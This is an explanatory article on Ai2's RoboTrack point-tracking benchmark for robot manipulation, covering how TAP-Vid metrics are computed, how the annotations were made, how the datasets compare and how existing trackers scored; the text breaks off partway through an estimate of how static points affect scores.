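# RoboTrack: Ai2's point-tracking benchmark, training data and models for robot manipulation

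## What point tracking is and how it is scored

RoboTrack is a benchmark and a collection of training data for point tracking, the task of following one spot on a surface through a video. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released it on 23 November 2026 for work on robotic manipulation, in which robot arms grasp, move and handle objects. It includes RoboTrack-Bench, a test set of real videos in which people marked the correct tracks, and RoboTrack-15M, a set of simulated videos for training. Ai2 also released two trackers, RoboTracker and RoboTracker-Warp. In its announcement, *RoboTrack*, Ai2 explained that robotics systems often rely on off-the-shelf trackers to label motion in videos and to provide feedback while a robot works. Those trackers score well on the established robotics benchmarks. Ai2 asked whether they would still score well outside controlled tabletop settings, in cluttered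 rooms with changing viewpoints and many kinds of object.

Any answer depends on differences of a few points in Average Jaccard (AJ), a score from 0 to 100 that combines two kinds of error. How much these differences matter depends on which mistakes the score counts and how exact the human labels are.

### The task

*TAP-Vid* (Doersch, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) gave the task its present form and named it "tracking any point". A tracker receives a video and a list of query points. Each query point (x, y, t) specifies a position in the image and the frame in which it applies. For each query point, the tracker outputs a position in every frame and a yes-or-no label for whether the point is hidden there. These positions and labels make up the point's track.

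Ai2 gives the example of a laboratory robot that has to line up the tip of a pipette with the opening of a tube. If someone clicks on the tip in the first frame, the tracker must give the tip's position in every later frame. When the gripper passes in front of the tip, the tracker must mark it as hidden, or occluded. When the tip comes back into view, the tracker must find the same tip again and not a similar-looking one in the rack behind it. A point can be hidden by another object or by another part of the pipette, and it also counts as hidden when it leaves the picture.

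Doersch and colleagues treat the position a tracker outputs for a hidden point as meaningless and do not score it, so a tracker gains nothing by correctly guessing where the pipette tip is behind the gripper. They also restrict the task to points that a single pixel can identify unambiguously, which rules out liquids, gases and transparent objects. The liquid inside the pipette is therefore excluded, and a clear plastic tip is a borderline case.

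### How it differs from related tasks

Optical flow, the task most closely related to point tracking, estimates how each pixel moves from one frame to another, usually the next. *AllTracker* (Harley, You and colleagues, 2025) describes its point tracker as estimating flow between the query frame and every other frame of the video, matching one frame with hundreds. Another way to track a point is to chain ordinary flow, moving the pipette tip by the estimated flow from each frame to the next. Doersch and colleagues tried this with RAFT, a strong flow method, and found two problems. Small errors add up because nothing corrects them. Chaining also doesn't handle occlusion properly, because once a gripper finger covers the tip, the flow at that pixel is the finger's motion, and the estimate can slide away with the finger. On one of their test sets, chained RAFT reached an AJ of 30.0, against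 38.4 for TAP-Net, a fairly simple network that they trained for point tracking.

Object tracking follows a whole object with a box around it or a mask that covers its pixels. A box around a pipette shows roughly where the pipette is but not where its tip is, because the tip shifts inside the box whenever the pipette tilts. Boxes and masks lose information about rotation and, for soft objects, deformation.

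Pose estimation does recover rotation, because the pose of a rigid object is its position and orientation in space, six numbers in all. In *RoPT* (2026), a recent example of pose tracking, a robot arm carried an object along random paths at up to 20 centimetres per second, and the arm's calibrated position supplied the true pose for comparison. With the pipette's pose and a three-dimensional model of the pipette, a program could calculate where the tip is. But Vecerik, Doersch and colleagues (2023) point out in *RoboTAP* that pose is not well defined for deformable or symmetric objects and takes a lot of work to label accurately. A round pipette barrel looks much the same however far it has turned about its axis, and a crumpled cloth has no single orientation. A point tracker does not need a model of the object, and the object does not have to be rigid.

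A single point has a position but no orientation, but several tracks together can still yield a pose. For a comparison, *TCP4D* (2026), a study of how to follow a robot's gripper, tied each query point to a known spot on a 3D model of the gripper. It set the scale of the tracked points from the model's real dimensions, then found the rigid motion that best fitted all the points in each frame.

Some trackers follow hand-picked landmarks, such as the joints of the human body. This differs from point tracking because joints lie inside the body and have no exact spot on its surface. When Doersch and colleagues fine-tuned TAP-Net (trained the finished network further) on a dataset of human joints, its AJ on general web video fell from 46.6 to 36.4. Fine-tuning on arbitrary surface points slightly improved its results on joints.

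### The TAP-Vid protocol

The scoring rules of TAP-Vid, a benchmark built by Doersch and colleagues, have become the common standard. RoboTrack uses them unchanged, according to *Ai2, 실제 로봇 조작 영상용 포인트 추적 벤치마크와 시뮬레이션 학습 데이터 RoboTrack* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of Ai2's technical report.

All distances are measured in pixels on a 256 by 256 image, whatever the size of the original video. This makes scores comparable across videos, but the pixels are coarse. In a 1920 by 1080 video, one scoring pixel covers about 7.5 original pixels horizontally and 4.2 vertically.

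RoboTrack uses the "first" query mode, in which the query is the first frame where a point is visible and only later frames are scored. The "strided" mode instead takes a new query from the same track every five frames and scores every frame except the query frame. AJ scores from the two modes are not comparable. An appendix to *TAP-Vid* (2022) reports that TAP-Net's AJ on web video was 46.6 in "strided" mode and 38.5 in "first" mode. The "first" mode is harder because the query frame is, on average, further from the frames the tracker has to fill in.

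The protocol then yields three scores:

- **Occlusion accuracy (OA)** is the share of scored frames in which the visible-or-hidden label is correct.
- **Position accuracy (δavg)** looks only at frames in which the point is truly visible. It takes the share of those positions that fall within 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels of the true position, and averages the five shares.
- **Average Jaccard (AJ)** uses the same five distances but brings in the visibility label as well.

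For AJ, every scored frame goes through a count at each distance threshold δ. A true positive (TP) is a visible point that the tracker labels visible and places within δ. A false positive (FP) is a point that the tracker labels visible although it is hidden or lies further than δ from the predicted position. A false negative (FN) is a visible point that the tracker labels hidden or places too far away. The Jaccard score at that threshold, and the average over all five, are:

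$$J_\delta = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}, \qquad AJ = \frac{J_1 + J_2 + J_4 + J_8 + J_{16}}{5}$$

AJ is usually multiplied by 100. A visible point that the tracker labels visible but puts in the wrong place counts as both a false positive and a false negative, so it enters the denominator twice, which makes AJ a harsh score. For example, if a tracker gets every visibility label right and places half of the visible points within the threshold, its Jaccard score at that threshold is one third, rather than one half.

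DeepMind's published scoring code, *evaluation_datasets.py*, pools the counts from all points and frames in a video to compute that video's scores, then takes the unweighted mean across videos. A short clip with three tracks therefore affects the final score as much as a long clip with forty.

### A worked example

Suppose the pipette tip is visible in eight of its ten scored frames and hidden in the other two. The tracker labels it visible in seven of the eight, with position errors of 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 3, 3, 6 and 20 pixels. In the eighth visible frame, it wrongly labels the tip hidden, and its position is 12 pixels off. It correctly labels the tip hidden in one of the two hidden frames and wrongly labels it visible in the other.

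| Threshold (pixels) | TP | FP | FN | Jaccard | Visible points within threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2/14 = 14.3 | 2/8 = 25.0 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3/13 = 23.1 | 3/8 = 37.5 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5/11 = 45.5 | 5/8 = 62.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6/10 = 60.0 | 6/8 = 75.0 |
| 16 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6/10 = 60.0 | 7/8 = 87.5 |
| Average | | | | **AJ 40.6** | **δavg 57.5** |

In the first row, only two of the seven positions lie within one pixel. Each of the other five counts twice, as a false positive and a false negative. The hidden frame wrongly labelled visible adds a sixth false positive, and the visible frame wrongly labelled hidden adds a sixth false negative. Occlusion accuracy (OA) is 80 because the label is right in eight of ten frames.

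A score of 80 here doesn't show that the tracker can detect occlusion. A tracker that labelled the tip visible in every frame would also score 80, because the tip is visible in eight frames out of ten. OA also ignores position, so a tracker could follow the wrong object throughout without lowering its score.

Position accuracy, δavg, in turn ignores the tracker's visibility labels. It excludes frames where the tip is hidden, so wrongly labelling the tip visible in the hidden frame doesn't lower the score. The frame with the 12-pixel error counts as a success at the 16-pixel threshold, although the tracker labelled the tip hidden there. A robot that relied on the visibility label would have ignored that position.

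AJ is the main score because it catches both kinds of mistake, but it does not show which kind lowered it. In the example, position errors lower AJ more than label errors do. Perfect positions with the same labels would raise AJ from 40.6 to 77.8, while perfect labels with the same positions would raise it only to 44.1. The other two scores are therefore worth reporting beside AJ.

AJ can also be higher when a tracker labels a point hidden than when it labels the point visible but misplaces it badly. Suppose the tracker had labelled the tip hidden in the frame where it was 20 pixels off. That label would be wrong, so OA would drop from 80 to 70. But AJ would rise from 40.6 to 44.7, because a wrong "hidden" counts once against the tracker and a badly misplaced "visible" counts twice. This seems reasonable for a robot, because a controller can wait for a lost point to come back, while a confident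 wrong position may send the arm to the wrong place.

All three scores count every error beyond 16 pixels equally, so a miss of 20 pixels is scored the same as a jump to the other side of the image. They also treat each frame separately, so a track that stays three pixels to the left of the tip gets the same score as one that jitters three pixels in every direction, though the two may have quite different effects on a robot that steers by them.

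### How exact the human labels are

The thresholds of one and two pixels are strict enough that errors in the labels matter. In real video the true track is unknown, so people have to label it by hand. Annotators for TAP-Vid chose objects, preferably moving ones, then picked points on each object and clicked on their positions over time. A second annotator checked and corrected each track, and this review continued until the last annotator agreed with all the labels.

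Software filled in the frames between clicks. It computed optical flow for the whole video and, for each pair of clicks, searched for the path whose steps best matched that flow. If a path looked wrong, annotators split it by adding another click. Even with this help, annotating 30 points in a ten-second clip took about 3.3 hours.

Doersch and colleagues checked the procedure on simulated videos, where the true tracks are known. The annotators' tracks scored an AJ of 81.4 and a δavg of 90.0 with the flow tool, and an AJ of 74.7 without it. The researchers also had different people annotate the same points in real videos. Two annotators agreed on visibility in 95.5% of cases and were within four pixels of each other in 92.5%, but within one pixel in only 51.8%. Their agreement on position averaged about 84% over the five thresholds.

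So 100 is not a realistic target on human-labelled video. These figures are not a firm ceiling, because the simulated clips were only two seconds long and label quality varies between test sets. They do suggest that label noise accounts for much of the difference between good trackers at the one-pixel threshold. Comparing two trackers on the same test set is still fairly safe, since both are scored against the same noisy labels. Ai2's question depends on comparing one tracker's scores on two test sets, which takes more care.

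### The four older test sets

Ai2 compared RoboTrack-Bench with four older test sets, two of robots and two of general video. Three of the four come from TAP-Vid. TAP-Vid also includes Kubric, a set of short simulated clips of objects dropping into a scene, which researchers use mainly for training.

| Test set | Footage | Videos | Frames per video | Points per video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTAP | Real robots | 265 | 272 on average | 44 on average |
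| RGB-Stacking | Simulated robot | 50 | 250 | 30 |
| DAVIS | Real, general | 30 | 34 to 104 | 22 on average |
| Kinetics | Real, from YouTube | 1,189 | 250 | 26 on average |

RoboTAP is the closest forerunner of RoboTrack-Bench. Vecerik and colleagues made it to test the tracker in a robot-control system. In most of its videos, a person operates the robot remotely. A fixed camera recorded 103 of the videos, and a camera on the robot's wrist recorded the other 162.

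RGB-Stacking shows a simulated robot arm that a human operator controls to play with plain geometric blocks. The blocks have no surface texture, look alike from several sides, and are often covered by the gripper. The labels are exact because the simulator records where every object is. A program moves each point with its object, projects it into the image, and marks it hidden when something blocks the camera's view of it.

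DAVIS consists of short clips that other researchers selected as hard cases for following an object's outline. The clips tend to be continuous shots with smooth motion. Kinetics is a far larger set of ten-second YouTube clips of people doing things, often with shaky cameras, poor lighting and cuts.

These differences reversed the ranking of two trackers as early as 2022. PIPs, which searches for a point near its last known position, beat TAP-Net on DAVIS by 42.0 AJ to 38.4 but lost on RGB-Stacking by 37.3 to 59.9. Doersch and colleagues suggest that local search suits the smooth motion in DAVIS but fails after a long occlusion, and that the blocks' plain surfaces may also have hurt PIPs. A high score on one dataset was therefore poor evidence that a tracker would do well on another, even when both contained solid objects that were in plain view much of the time.

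Like Ai2 after them, Demler, Chauhan and Gkioxari (2025) doubted that the older sets were hard enough. In *Is This Tracker On?*, they argued that existing benchmarks largely lacked the complex motion, occlusion and variety of objects found in real scenes, and they built a new one partly from first-person recordings.

A more specific weakness of RoboTAP is that 3,951 of its 11,592 points stay still in the image. Some belong to the background behind a fixed camera, and others to a gripper that moves with its wrist-mounted camera. In Vecerik and colleagues' results, the tracker from *TAPIR* (2023) scored 59.6 AJ on RoboTAP as a whole, but 78.3 on the still points and only 49.0 on the moving ones. A robot usually most needs to follow the moving points, so a test set with many still points can make a tracker look much better suited to manipulation than it is.

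## RoboTrack-Bench: 307 annotated videos of robots and hands

RoboTrack-Bench has 307 real videos with 2,522 tracks, and nearly all its points move. Ai2 asked its annotators to prioritize points that move or become hidden over the many still background points in robot videos. This avoids RoboTAP's main weakness but makes scores on the two test sets harder to compare.

RoboTAP has slightly fewer videos (265) than RoboTrack-Bench but more than four times as many tracks. Each RoboTrack-Bench clip's score is based on only about eight points, so it can fall by an eighth or more if a tracker loses one of them early.

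### Where the clips come from

Ai2 took the clips from four existing datasets:

- **DROID** is a large collection of recordings of real robots at work. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a test of video-generating models that also draws on DROID, puts its size at 76,000 episodes across many environments, objects and tasks.
- **MolmoAct 2** is Ai2's own robot-control model, which Ai2 released together with new robot recordings.
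- **EgoVerse** supplies clips of a robot called EVA and of human hands.
- **Ego-Exo4D** shows people carrying out skilled activities, filmed at the same time by a camera on the person's head and by cameras standing apart.

The table follows Park's summary of the technical report, with tracks per clip calculated from its totals. Third-person (exocentric) clips come from a camera set apart from the action, and first-person (egocentric) clips from one on the robot's wrist or the person's head.

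| Source | Robot or hands | Clips | Tracks | Tracks per clip | Third-person / first-person clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROID | Franka arm | 167 | 1,300 | 7.8 | 115 / 52 |
| MolmoAct 2 | Two-armed YAM robot, SO-100 arm | 48 | 520 | 10.8 | 37 / 11 |
| EgoVerse | EVA robot, human hands | 50 | 506 | 10.1 | 25 / 25 |
| Ego-Exo4D | Human hands | 42 | 196 | 4.7 | 21 / 21 |
| Total | | 307 | 2,522 | 8.2 | 198 / 109 |

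The benchmark covers four kinds of robot, but not evenly. The final score is an average over clips, so DROID's Franka arm accounts for 54% of it. A tracker that did well on the Franka arm and poorly on the other robots could still get a respectable score. Averaging over clips also gives a track in an Ego-Exo4D clip more than twice the weight, on average, of one in a MolmoAct 2 clip, because Ego-Exo4D clips have fewer tracks.

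Ai2 picked 167 of RoboTrack-Bench's clips from DROID, a much larger collection. *RoboTrustBench* also sampled DROID, and spread its examples over types of scene, object and task. Neither Ai2's announcement nor Park's summary describes a similar rule for RoboTrack-Bench, so it is hard to know how well its clips represent the datasets they come from.

The clips range from 26 to 785 frames and average 223, compared with 272 for RoboTAP. Longer clips tend to be harder because a tracker must follow each point to the end.

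All the videos are at least 640 by 360 pixels, and some are 1920 by 1080 or 1408 by 1408. One scoring pixel covers 5.5 by 5.5 original pixels in the square videos but only 2.5 by 1.4 in the smallest ones, so annotators of the smallest videos have to click within a pixel or two of the right spot to meet the strictest threshold. Doersch and colleagues chose YouTube clips available in 720p for *TAP-Vid* because higher resolution helped annotators label accurately. Labels on RoboTrack-Bench's smallest videos may be less exact, but checking this directly would require two people to label the same points independently.

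### How annotators made the tracks

According to Park, an annotator first picks five moving points in a video. The annotator then labels each point as part of the robot's or person's body, an object that the robot or person handles, or a static object. A point on a static object, such as a mug that nobody touches, still moves across the image when a wrist or head camera turns. Ai2 added these labels so that researchers can compare trackers on each group.

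Software then generates a helper track for each point using an optical flow method called SEA-RAFT. According to Harley and colleagues, SEA-RAFT first makes a coarse estimate of the motion between two frames. It then compares visual features of the two images, refines the estimate in several rounds, and enlarges the result to full resolution. The annotator corrects the helper track wherever it drifts off the point.

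The annotator also marks the spans in which the point is hidden, since flow alone can't detect them.

Ai2 followed the approach of *TAP-Vid*, whose figures suggest how much correction is involved. Its annotators clicked about ten times in each unbroken stretch of visibility. These stretches lasted 57 frames on average, so annotators clicked roughly once every six frames. When two clicks were fewer than five frames apart, the software drew a straight line between them instead of using the flow. Annotators could also switch to straight lines whenever the flow was unhelpful.

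Finally, a second group of annotators checks every track frame by frame. Park reports that Ai2 kept only the tracks that were correct throughout. This seems to differ from TAP-Vid, where the second annotators repaired faulty tracks until everyone agreed.

The figure of five points per video doesn't fit the average of 8.2 tracks per clip. Three of the four sources average well over five, and MolmoAct 2 averages more than ten. Only Ego-Exo4D, at 4.7, looks like five points per clip with a few rejected. Annotators may have chosen five points per object, as Vecerik and colleagues did for RoboTAP (with another five on the background), or some videos may have gone through several rounds of annotation. Neither Ai2 nor Park explains the difference.

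### What kinds of points the benchmark contains

Few points in RoboTrack-Bench are static, largely because annotators were told to choose moving ones. Park reports that Ai2 counted 2.2% of the points as static, or about 55 tracks. The share is 20% for RoboTAP and 37% for RGB-Stacking, the set of simulated block-stacking videos.

These shares differ from those the datasets' creators gave, so Ai2 must have used its own definition of "static". Vecerik and colleagues counted 34% of RoboTAP's points as static. In RGB-Stacking, 10 of the 30 points in each video (33%) are static by design. Static points are far rarer in RoboTrack-Bench on either count.

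This difference could lower scores even if the new scenes were no harder. On RoboTAP, the TAPIR tracker scored 29.3 AJ higher on static points than on moving ones. With a gap of that size, cutting the share of static points from 20% to 2.2% would lower the overall score by about 5 AJ. If the share started at 34%, Vecerik and colleagues' figure, the drop would be about 9 AJ.

These are rough estimates, because AJ averages over videos rather than points, and newer trackers may have a smaller gap. Still, a drop of a few AJ points between RoboTAP and RoboTrack-Bench is not enough to show that clutter, new robots or changing viewpoints caused it. A fairer comparison would score the same trackers on only the moving points in both sets, which is possible because Vecerik and colleagues labelled RoboTAP's points as static or moving.

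Occlusion differs much less between the two. In RoboTrack-Bench, 57% of the points are hidden at least once, compared with 56% in RoboTAP and about 45% in Kinetics, the large set of YouTube clips. These shares don't show how long the points stay hidden, since a point that a finger covers for two frames counts the same as one that a closed gripper hides for half the clip.

In RoboTrack-Bench, 39% of the points, or about 980 tracks, disappear and later return. These tracks test whether a tracker can find the same spot again.

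Demler and colleagues had already built a test set in 2025 that made point tracking harder in similar ways. They report that it has 14 times as many reappearances per track and 4.5 times as many moving points as existing benchmarks. RoboTrack-Bench's main addition is its range of real manipulation footage, which shows several robots and human hands from both kinds of viewpoint.

The focus on movement also leaves only about 55 static tracks, so the benchmark can barely detect whether a tracker lets still points drift. A robot with a fixed camera sometimes needs those points, such as the opening of a tube standing in a rack. RoboTAP remains the better test of tracking still points.

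### Could the labels favour some trackers?

The helper tracks could bias the benchmark towards trackers that work like optical flow. Annotators correct a helper track when they can see it is wrong, but they may leave small errors alone. The instructions for *TAP-Vid* even included a diagram of how far the software's position could acceptably be from the annotator's. If SEA-RAFT tends to err by a pixel in a certain direction, some of that error could end up in the labels, and a tracker with the same tendency would score higher than it should.

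This matters because one of Ai2's own models, RoboTracker, is a fine-tuned version of AllTracker. Harley and colleagues say that SEA-RAFT and its predecessor, RAFT, inspired the way AllTracker refines and enlarges coarse flow estimates. But AllTracker processes 16 frames at a time instead of SEA-RAFT's two, and adds layers that pass information between frames.

The best evidence on this question comes from Doersch and colleagues' test of their annotators on simulated videos. Flow assistance raised the share of positions within one pixel of the truth from 41.2% to 66.6%. The share within four pixels barely changed, going from 96.3% to 96.2%. This suggests that flow makes labels more exact overall, and that any bias would mainly affect the one- and two-pixel thresholds.

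But the test measured only the size of the errors, not whether the remaining ones resembled those of flow-based trackers. It also used short simulated clips and the older RAFT. The benchmark may therefore still be biased. A more direct test would have annotators label some RoboTrack-Bench clips without flow and then check whether the ranking of trackers changes.

If the bias exists, it should help AllTracker and RoboTracker about equally, because they share an architecture. It would matter more in a comparison between AllTracker and a tracker with a very different design, especially if the gap between their scores is small. The same problem would apply to RoboTAP, DAVIS and Kinetics, whose annotators also had flow assistance.

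Ai2 keeps only fully correct tracks, and those that fail a frame-by-frame check are probably the hard ones, such as a point on a plain surface that turns quickly or one that keeps slipping behind a finger. If Ai2 discarded them rather than repairing them, the benchmark would be easier than the footage it came from. Annotators may also avoid such points from the start. Doersch and colleagues acknowledge that human annotators can only follow points with some visible texture, which would rule out many spots on smooth plastic or metal.

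A large share of points disappear and return, so the checks did not remove every difficult track. A rejection rate, especially one broken down by source, would be more informative, but neither Ai2's nor Park's description of the annotation includes one.

Discarding hard tracks would tend to raise scores, so it can't explain why a tracker does worse on RoboTrack-Bench than on RoboTAP. But it could hide differences between trackers, because one that is unusually good at the hardest points would be tested on fewer of them. RGB-Stacking partly makes up for this, because its blocks are textureless and its labels are exact.

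### The same points from two cameras

RoboTrack-Bench includes 33 pairs of videos from DROID and Ego-Exo4D in which two cameras recorded the same scene at the same time. Ai2 had annotators mark the same physical points in both videos and aligned the frames in time, so researchers can look up a point's position and visibility in each view at any moment.

The two views often show different things. *Ego-Exo4D* (2023) explains that a first-person camera captures in detail how hands interact with nearby objects, while a third-person camera captures the whole body and its surroundings. On a robot, the gripper may hide the pipette tip from the wrist camera while a side camera still shows it.

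Ai2 intends the pairs for research on pointing, matching and tracking across several views. One task could be to find a point from one video in the other video at the same moment, which is difficult when the object looks much larger in one view or is seen from a different angle. A system could also use both videos to track a point, following it in one while it is hidden in the other. If researchers know where the two cameras are, they can also calculate the point's position in three dimensions.

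The pairs also allow a cleaner test of how viewpoint affects tracking. If a tracker does worse on first-person clips in general, the cause may be the camera's motion or the different objects and tasks in those clips. Both clips in a pair have the same objects, actions and physical points, so a consistent difference in score between the two views would be much stronger evidence that the viewpoint is responsible. With only 33 pairs, this test could detect a large effect but might miss a small one.

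The standard score treats the 66 paired videos as separate clips. Each pair shows one event twice, so the 307 clips show at most 274 different events.

### Getting the videos

The download on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, contains 265 of the benchmark's 307 videos. For the other 42, which come from Ego-Exo4D, Park explains that Ai2 supplies only the identifier of the original video and the start and end of the clip. Users have to get permission to use Ego-Exo4D, then run a script that downloads the originals and cuts them. *EgoExoBench*, another benchmark built partly on Ego-Exo4D, leaves out that dataset's videos because of licence restrictions.

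People who skip this step lose almost 14% of the clips. Ego-Exo4D contributes 21 videos from each viewpoint, which suggests they are all paired. If so, the public download contains only 12 of the 33 pairs. Scores on the 265 public videos are not interchangeable with scores on the full benchmark, so anyone reporting a result needs to say which version they used.

RoboTrack-Bench can also be confused with *RoboTrack Real v3*, a point-tracking dataset in Claru's catalogue with 318 robot videos from an account called RoboTrack24. The entry mentions no connection to Ai2, and the number of videos differs, so it should not be mistaken for RoboTrack-Bench.

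Even users with the full set may not reproduce Ai2's scores exactly, because cutting the Ego-Exo4D clips involves compressing them again. According to the instructions that accompany the code, AllTracker and RoboTracker both scored about 0.1 AJ higher with the re-encoded clips than in the technical report, while scores on the other 265 videos matched to within 0.01. The average over the 42 Ego-Exo4D clips must therefore have risen by about 0.7, apparently from compression alone. The comparison between the two trackers barely changed because both scores rose by about the same amount. But a difference of 0.1 AJ means very little between research groups that prepared their own copies of the videos.

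## How existing trackers did on the new benchmark

Nearly all the existing trackers that Ai2 tested scored 3.0 to 6.6 AJ lower on RoboTrack-Bench than on RoboTAP, the older set of real robot videos. Ai2 ran the trackers itself, in the same way, on both of these and on RGB-Stacking, DAVIS and Kinetics. The lower scores support Ai2's suspicion that RoboTAP makes trackers look better than they are. The cause is less clear, because RoboTrack-Bench and RoboTAP differ in the points they contain as well as in their scenes.

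Ai2 mentions four leading trackers, but Park lists five: CoTracker3, TAPNext, BootsTAPNext, AllTracker and CoWTracker. Ai2 probably counts TAPNext and BootsTAPNext as one, since BootsTAPNext is TAPNext with further training. CoTracker3 has several versions, one of which is the exception to the drop.

### How CoTracker3 and TAPNext work

AllTracker and CoWTracker track every pixel in a frame at once. CoTracker3 and TAPNext track only chosen points, using very different methods.

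*CoTracker3* (Karaev, Makarov and colleagues, 2025) describes a tracker that follows many points jointly. It starts by assuming that no point moves. It then compares the image around each query point with the image around its current guess in every other frame, and a neural network uses the comparison to correct the guess. The tracker repeats this several times, updating its estimates of both position and visibility. In each round, the network passes information between frames and between points, so the visible barrel of a pipette can help it work out where a covered tip has gone. When the researchers removed the links between points, position accuracy in a simulated test set fell from 41.0 to 35.9 on hidden points, but only from 72.9 to 71.3 on visible ones.

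The tracker has two versions. The online version processes a video in overlapping windows and can run indefinitely. The offline version processes the whole video at once, so it can use later frames to work out where a hidden point went, but memory limits the video's length.

Karaev and colleagues trained both versions first on Kubric, the simulated clips of falling objects, and then on 15,000 unlabelled real videos. For each batch of real videos, they picked one of four existing trackers at random as the teacher and trained CoTracker3 to reproduce its tracks, known as pseudo-labels. CoTracker3 outperformed all four teachers, which had been trained only on simulated video. The researchers suggest that the teachers' errors partly cancel out, that the teachers have different strengths, and that training on real footage helps even when the labels are imperfect. On RoboTAP, the training on real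 videos raised the online version's AJ from 60.8 to 66.4.

*TAPNext* (Zholus, Doersch and colleagues, 2025) treats tracking as next-token prediction, the task used to train language models. It predicts where a point is in the next frame from the frames so far, as a language model predicts the next word from the words so far. It cuts each frame into small patches and adds a slot for each tracked point. The slot in the query frame holds the known position, and the model fills in the later slots one frame at a time. It picks each coordinate from 256 possible values, then averages over nearby values to get a finer position. It doesn't use later frames, so it can run with little delay while a robot is moving.

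TAPNext keeps a running memory of each point and updates it even while the point is hidden, so it can pick the point up again without a special mechanism for searching or matching. But this memory doesn't last well. The model was trained on 48-frame clips, and the supplement to *TAPNext* shows its RoboTAP score falling from 82.7 AJ on clips shorter than 100 frames to 38.4 on clips of 300 to 500 frames and 18.4 on longer ones.

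BootsTAPNext is TAPNext after further training on pseudo-labels for 15 million real videos, a thousand times as many as CoTracker3 used. It does better than TAPNext at every clip length, but still scores only 21.6 on RoboTAP clips of more than 500 frames.

### The scores

The first two columns of scores in the table below are Ai2's, as Park quotes them. The other four come from the developers of CoTracker3 and TAPNext. All scores are AJ in "first" mode, and "real video" means further training on pseudo-labels.

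| Tracker | RoboTrack-Bench (Ai2) | RoboTAP (Ai2) | RoboTAP | RGB-Stacking | DAVIS | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoWTracker | 63.9 | 70.5 | – | – | – | – |
| AllTracker | about 62.5 | – | – | – | – | – |
| BootsTAPNext | 60.2 | – | 64.6 | 66.2 | – | – |
| CoTracker3 offline, Kubric only | 59.8 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 74.0 | 63.3 | 53.5 |
| TAPNext | 55.1 | – | 60.1 | 77.2 | 62.4 | – |
| CoTracker3 online, Kubric only | – | – | 60.8 | 71.1 | 64.5 | 54.1 |
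| CoTracker3 offline, with real video | – | – | 64.7 | 74.3 | 64.4 | 54.7 |
| CoTracker3 online, with real video | – | – | 66.4 | 71.7 | 63.8 | 55.8 |

The AllTracker figure is approximate because it comes from a score of 62.64, which AllTracker got with re-encoded Ego-Exo4D clips. That score is about 0.1 higher than the one in Ai2's technical report.

CoWTracker had the highest score on RoboTrack-Bench but also the largest drop, from 70.5 AJ on RoboTAP to 63.9, so its lead over the other trackers shrank. The offline CoTracker3 trained only on Kubric was the only tracker whose score rose, slightly, from 59.2 to 59.8. CoWTracker's lead over it fell from 11.3 AJ to 4.1.

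The developers' scores are useful for seeing large differences between trackers, but small ones may come from how each group ran its tests. Karaev and colleagues tracked one query point at a time, with extra support points around it, on images shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. When Harley and colleagues compared CoTracker3 with AllTracker, they used larger images and a procedure that needed less computation. The version of CoTracker3 trained only on Kubric had a position accuracy of 73.7 on RoboTAP in the first set-up and 77.2 in the second. That 3.5-point gap is as large as some of the drops Ai2 found, though Ai2's are in AJ rather than position accuracy, so it was important for Ai2 to run every tracker itself.

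AllTracker's second place on RoboTrack-Bench is consistent with Harley and colleagues' comparison. On both robot datasets in that comparison, AllTracker was more accurate than the version of CoTracker3 trained on real video, scoring 83.4 to 81.6 on RoboTAP and 90.0 to 84.2 on RGB-Stacking. The two were within a point of each other on DAVIS and Kinetics.

RoboTrack-Bench is not harder than every older test set. The Kubric-only offline CoTracker3 scored 59.8 on it, compared with the 53.5 on Kinetics and 63.3 on DAVIS that its developers reported. Ai2 claims only that leading trackers do much worse on RoboTrack-Bench than on existing *robotics* benchmarks. "Much worse" describes the gap with RGB-Stacking better than the gap with RoboTAP. TAPNext scored 22 AJ higher on RGB-Stacking than on RoboTrack-Bench, while the largest drop from RoboTAP is 6.6 AJ.

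Chance could also account for part of the smaller drops. If, for illustration, a tracker's score varied from clip to clip with a standard deviation of 20 AJ, the difference between its averages on the two sets, one of 265 clips and the other of 307, would have a standard error of about 1.7 AJ. A drop of 6.6 would then be very unlikely to come from the choice of clips, but a drop of 3.0 could. The CoTracker3 version's rise of 0.6 would be too small to distinguish from chance. Comparisons between trackers on the same clips are more reliable, because every tracker is tested on the same easy and hard videos.

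### Real video helps on one test and hurts on another

Further training on real video, which produced BootsTAPNext, raised TAPNext's score on RoboTrack-Bench from 55.1 to 60.2 AJ. On RGB-Stacking, a set of simulated block-stacking videos, it lowered the score from 77.2 to 66.2, according to the supplement to *TAPNext*. Park describes the same reversal in Ai2's results.

TAPNext has the highest RGB-Stacking score in the table and the lowest RoboTrack-Bench score. Anyone choosing between TAPNext and BootsTAPNext for a real robot by RGB-Stacking score would have picked the worse one.

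Something about BootsTAPNext's training probably caused its drop on simulated blocks. TAPNext had trained only on simulated video, and further training on real footage may have eroded the advantage this gave it. But learning from real video doesn't have to make a tracker worse on simulated blocks. CoTracker3 went through similar training, and its RGB-Stacking score rose from 71.1 to 71.7 in the online version and from 74.0 to 74.3 in the offline one.

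Visibility labels are one possible cause. Karaev and colleagues froze the part of CoTracker3 that predicts visibility while they trained it on real video. Without the freezing, average occlusion accuracy was 86.3 instead of 90.2, although position accuracy hardly changed. The AJ scores don't show whether BootsTAPNext lost accuracy on visibility, position or both, but its separate position and occlusion accuracy on RGB-Stacking would.

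The ranking reverses between simulated and real video, which is a good reason not to rely on the simulated RGB-Stacking benchmark, but a weaker reason to need RoboTrack-Bench. The two models already ranked in the same order on RoboTAP, which also uses real video, with 60.1 for TAPNext and 64.6 for BootsTAPNext.

### Harder scenes or harder points?

Ai2 built RoboTrack-Bench to test trackers on cluttered scenes, changing viewpoints and varied objects. If these conditions caused the drop from RoboTAP, trackers have a weakness that more varied training data might fix. But RoboTrack-Bench also has far fewer static points, which are easier to track: 2.2%, compared with 20% in RoboTAP, by Ai2's count.

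A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that CoWTracker scores 90 AJ on RoboTAP's static points (an invented figure). To reach 70.5 overall, it would then need about 65.6 on the moving ones:

$$0.20 \times 90 + 0.80 \times 65.6 \approx 70.5$$

Now keep both scores the same and change only the share of static points:

$$0.022 \times 90 + 0.978 \times 65.6 \approx 66.1$$

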